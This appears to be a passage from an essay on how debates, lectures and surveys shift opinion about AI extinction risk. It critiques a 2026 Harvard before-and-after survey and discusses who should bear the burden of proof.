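The vote is weak evidence about who argued better, and even weaker evidence about who bore the burden of proof. People who buy tickets for a debate on AI aren't typical of the public. The change was only three percentage points, which could occur without anyone changing their mind. If 1,000 people had voted beforehand and 83 of the motion's supporters had left without voting again, support would have fallen from 67% to 64%. The totals also don't show switches that cancel out. The result would be the same if 3% of voters switched one way, or if 20% switched that way and 17% switched the other. Someone who thought the danger was real but didn't think Bengio and Tegmark had proved it could honestly have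 voted either way.

### Before and after a lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched each person's answers, so they could see who had changed their mind.

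For the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They were told to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Using the middle of each range, the average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

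| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift wasn't simply due to having more room to move. The experts' result comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot may have decided they had known little before.

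Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 against the idea that both directions were equally likely. That figure overstates the evidence, because it compares an even split with a rate they picked afterward to fit the data best. If every rate had seemed equally plausible beforehand, the Bayes factor would be about 590. This is still strong evidence that people were more likely to raise their answer than lower it, but it doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

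It is harder to say why their views shifted. There was no comparison group that heard a different speaker or none. People who have just listened to a warning may feel they ought to sound worried, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people reporting on how well the event had worked, a conflict of interest that the paper makes plain. It would be much more informative if someone with no stake in the answer repeated the event and gave a sceptic the same 13 minutes on another evening.

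In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts read articles about AI safety instead of hearing a lecture. They became slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show that the articles had any effect. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study barely converged after eight weeks of argument. Both results fit the Harvard pattern, in which people who already knew the arguments changed their views least, but they don't confirm it because the three studies used different materials and questions.

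### Priorities and burdens

The Harvard survey also asked whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the event, 93% agreed, and afterwards 96% did. When other surveys used the same wording, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The lecture audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, so its figures don't show a rise in public concern.

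Before the event, 43% of the 89 respondents put the risk of catastrophe below 40%, but only 7% of all respondents did not agree that reducing it should be a global priority. So at least 36% thought catastrophe was less likely than not but still agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. These views are consistent, because the burden of proof for acting on a risk can be much lighter than the burden for believing that the worst will happen.

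Whether people consider extinction from AI a priority doesn't show who they think should bear the burden of proof. One person may want governments to study the danger but think critics must prove a model dangerous before anyone blocks it. Another may think extinction too unlikely to be a priority but still want developers to prove that their models are safe. These polls would count only the first person as worried, although the second wants the stricter rule.

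None of the experiments or surveys described here measured which side people think has the burden of proof in an argument about AI. Researchers could study this well with Bailenson and Rips's method. They could write a short exchange between someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who doesn't, use a pretest to match the strength of their claims, and swap the order for half the readers. If readers mostly assigned the burden to whoever spoke first, the order would matter more than the subject. If they assigned it to the pessimist in either order, that would suggest they presume AI is safe.

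A survey would need to ask about belief and action separately, and to ask two questions about action, each placing the burden of proof on a different side: "Should a company have to prove that an AI system is safe before releasing it?" and "Should a government have to prove that an AI system is dangerous before banning it?" Plenty of people might say yes to both, since both requirements sound like common sense. They would then have to decide what should happen to a system that nobody has proved either safe or dangerous.
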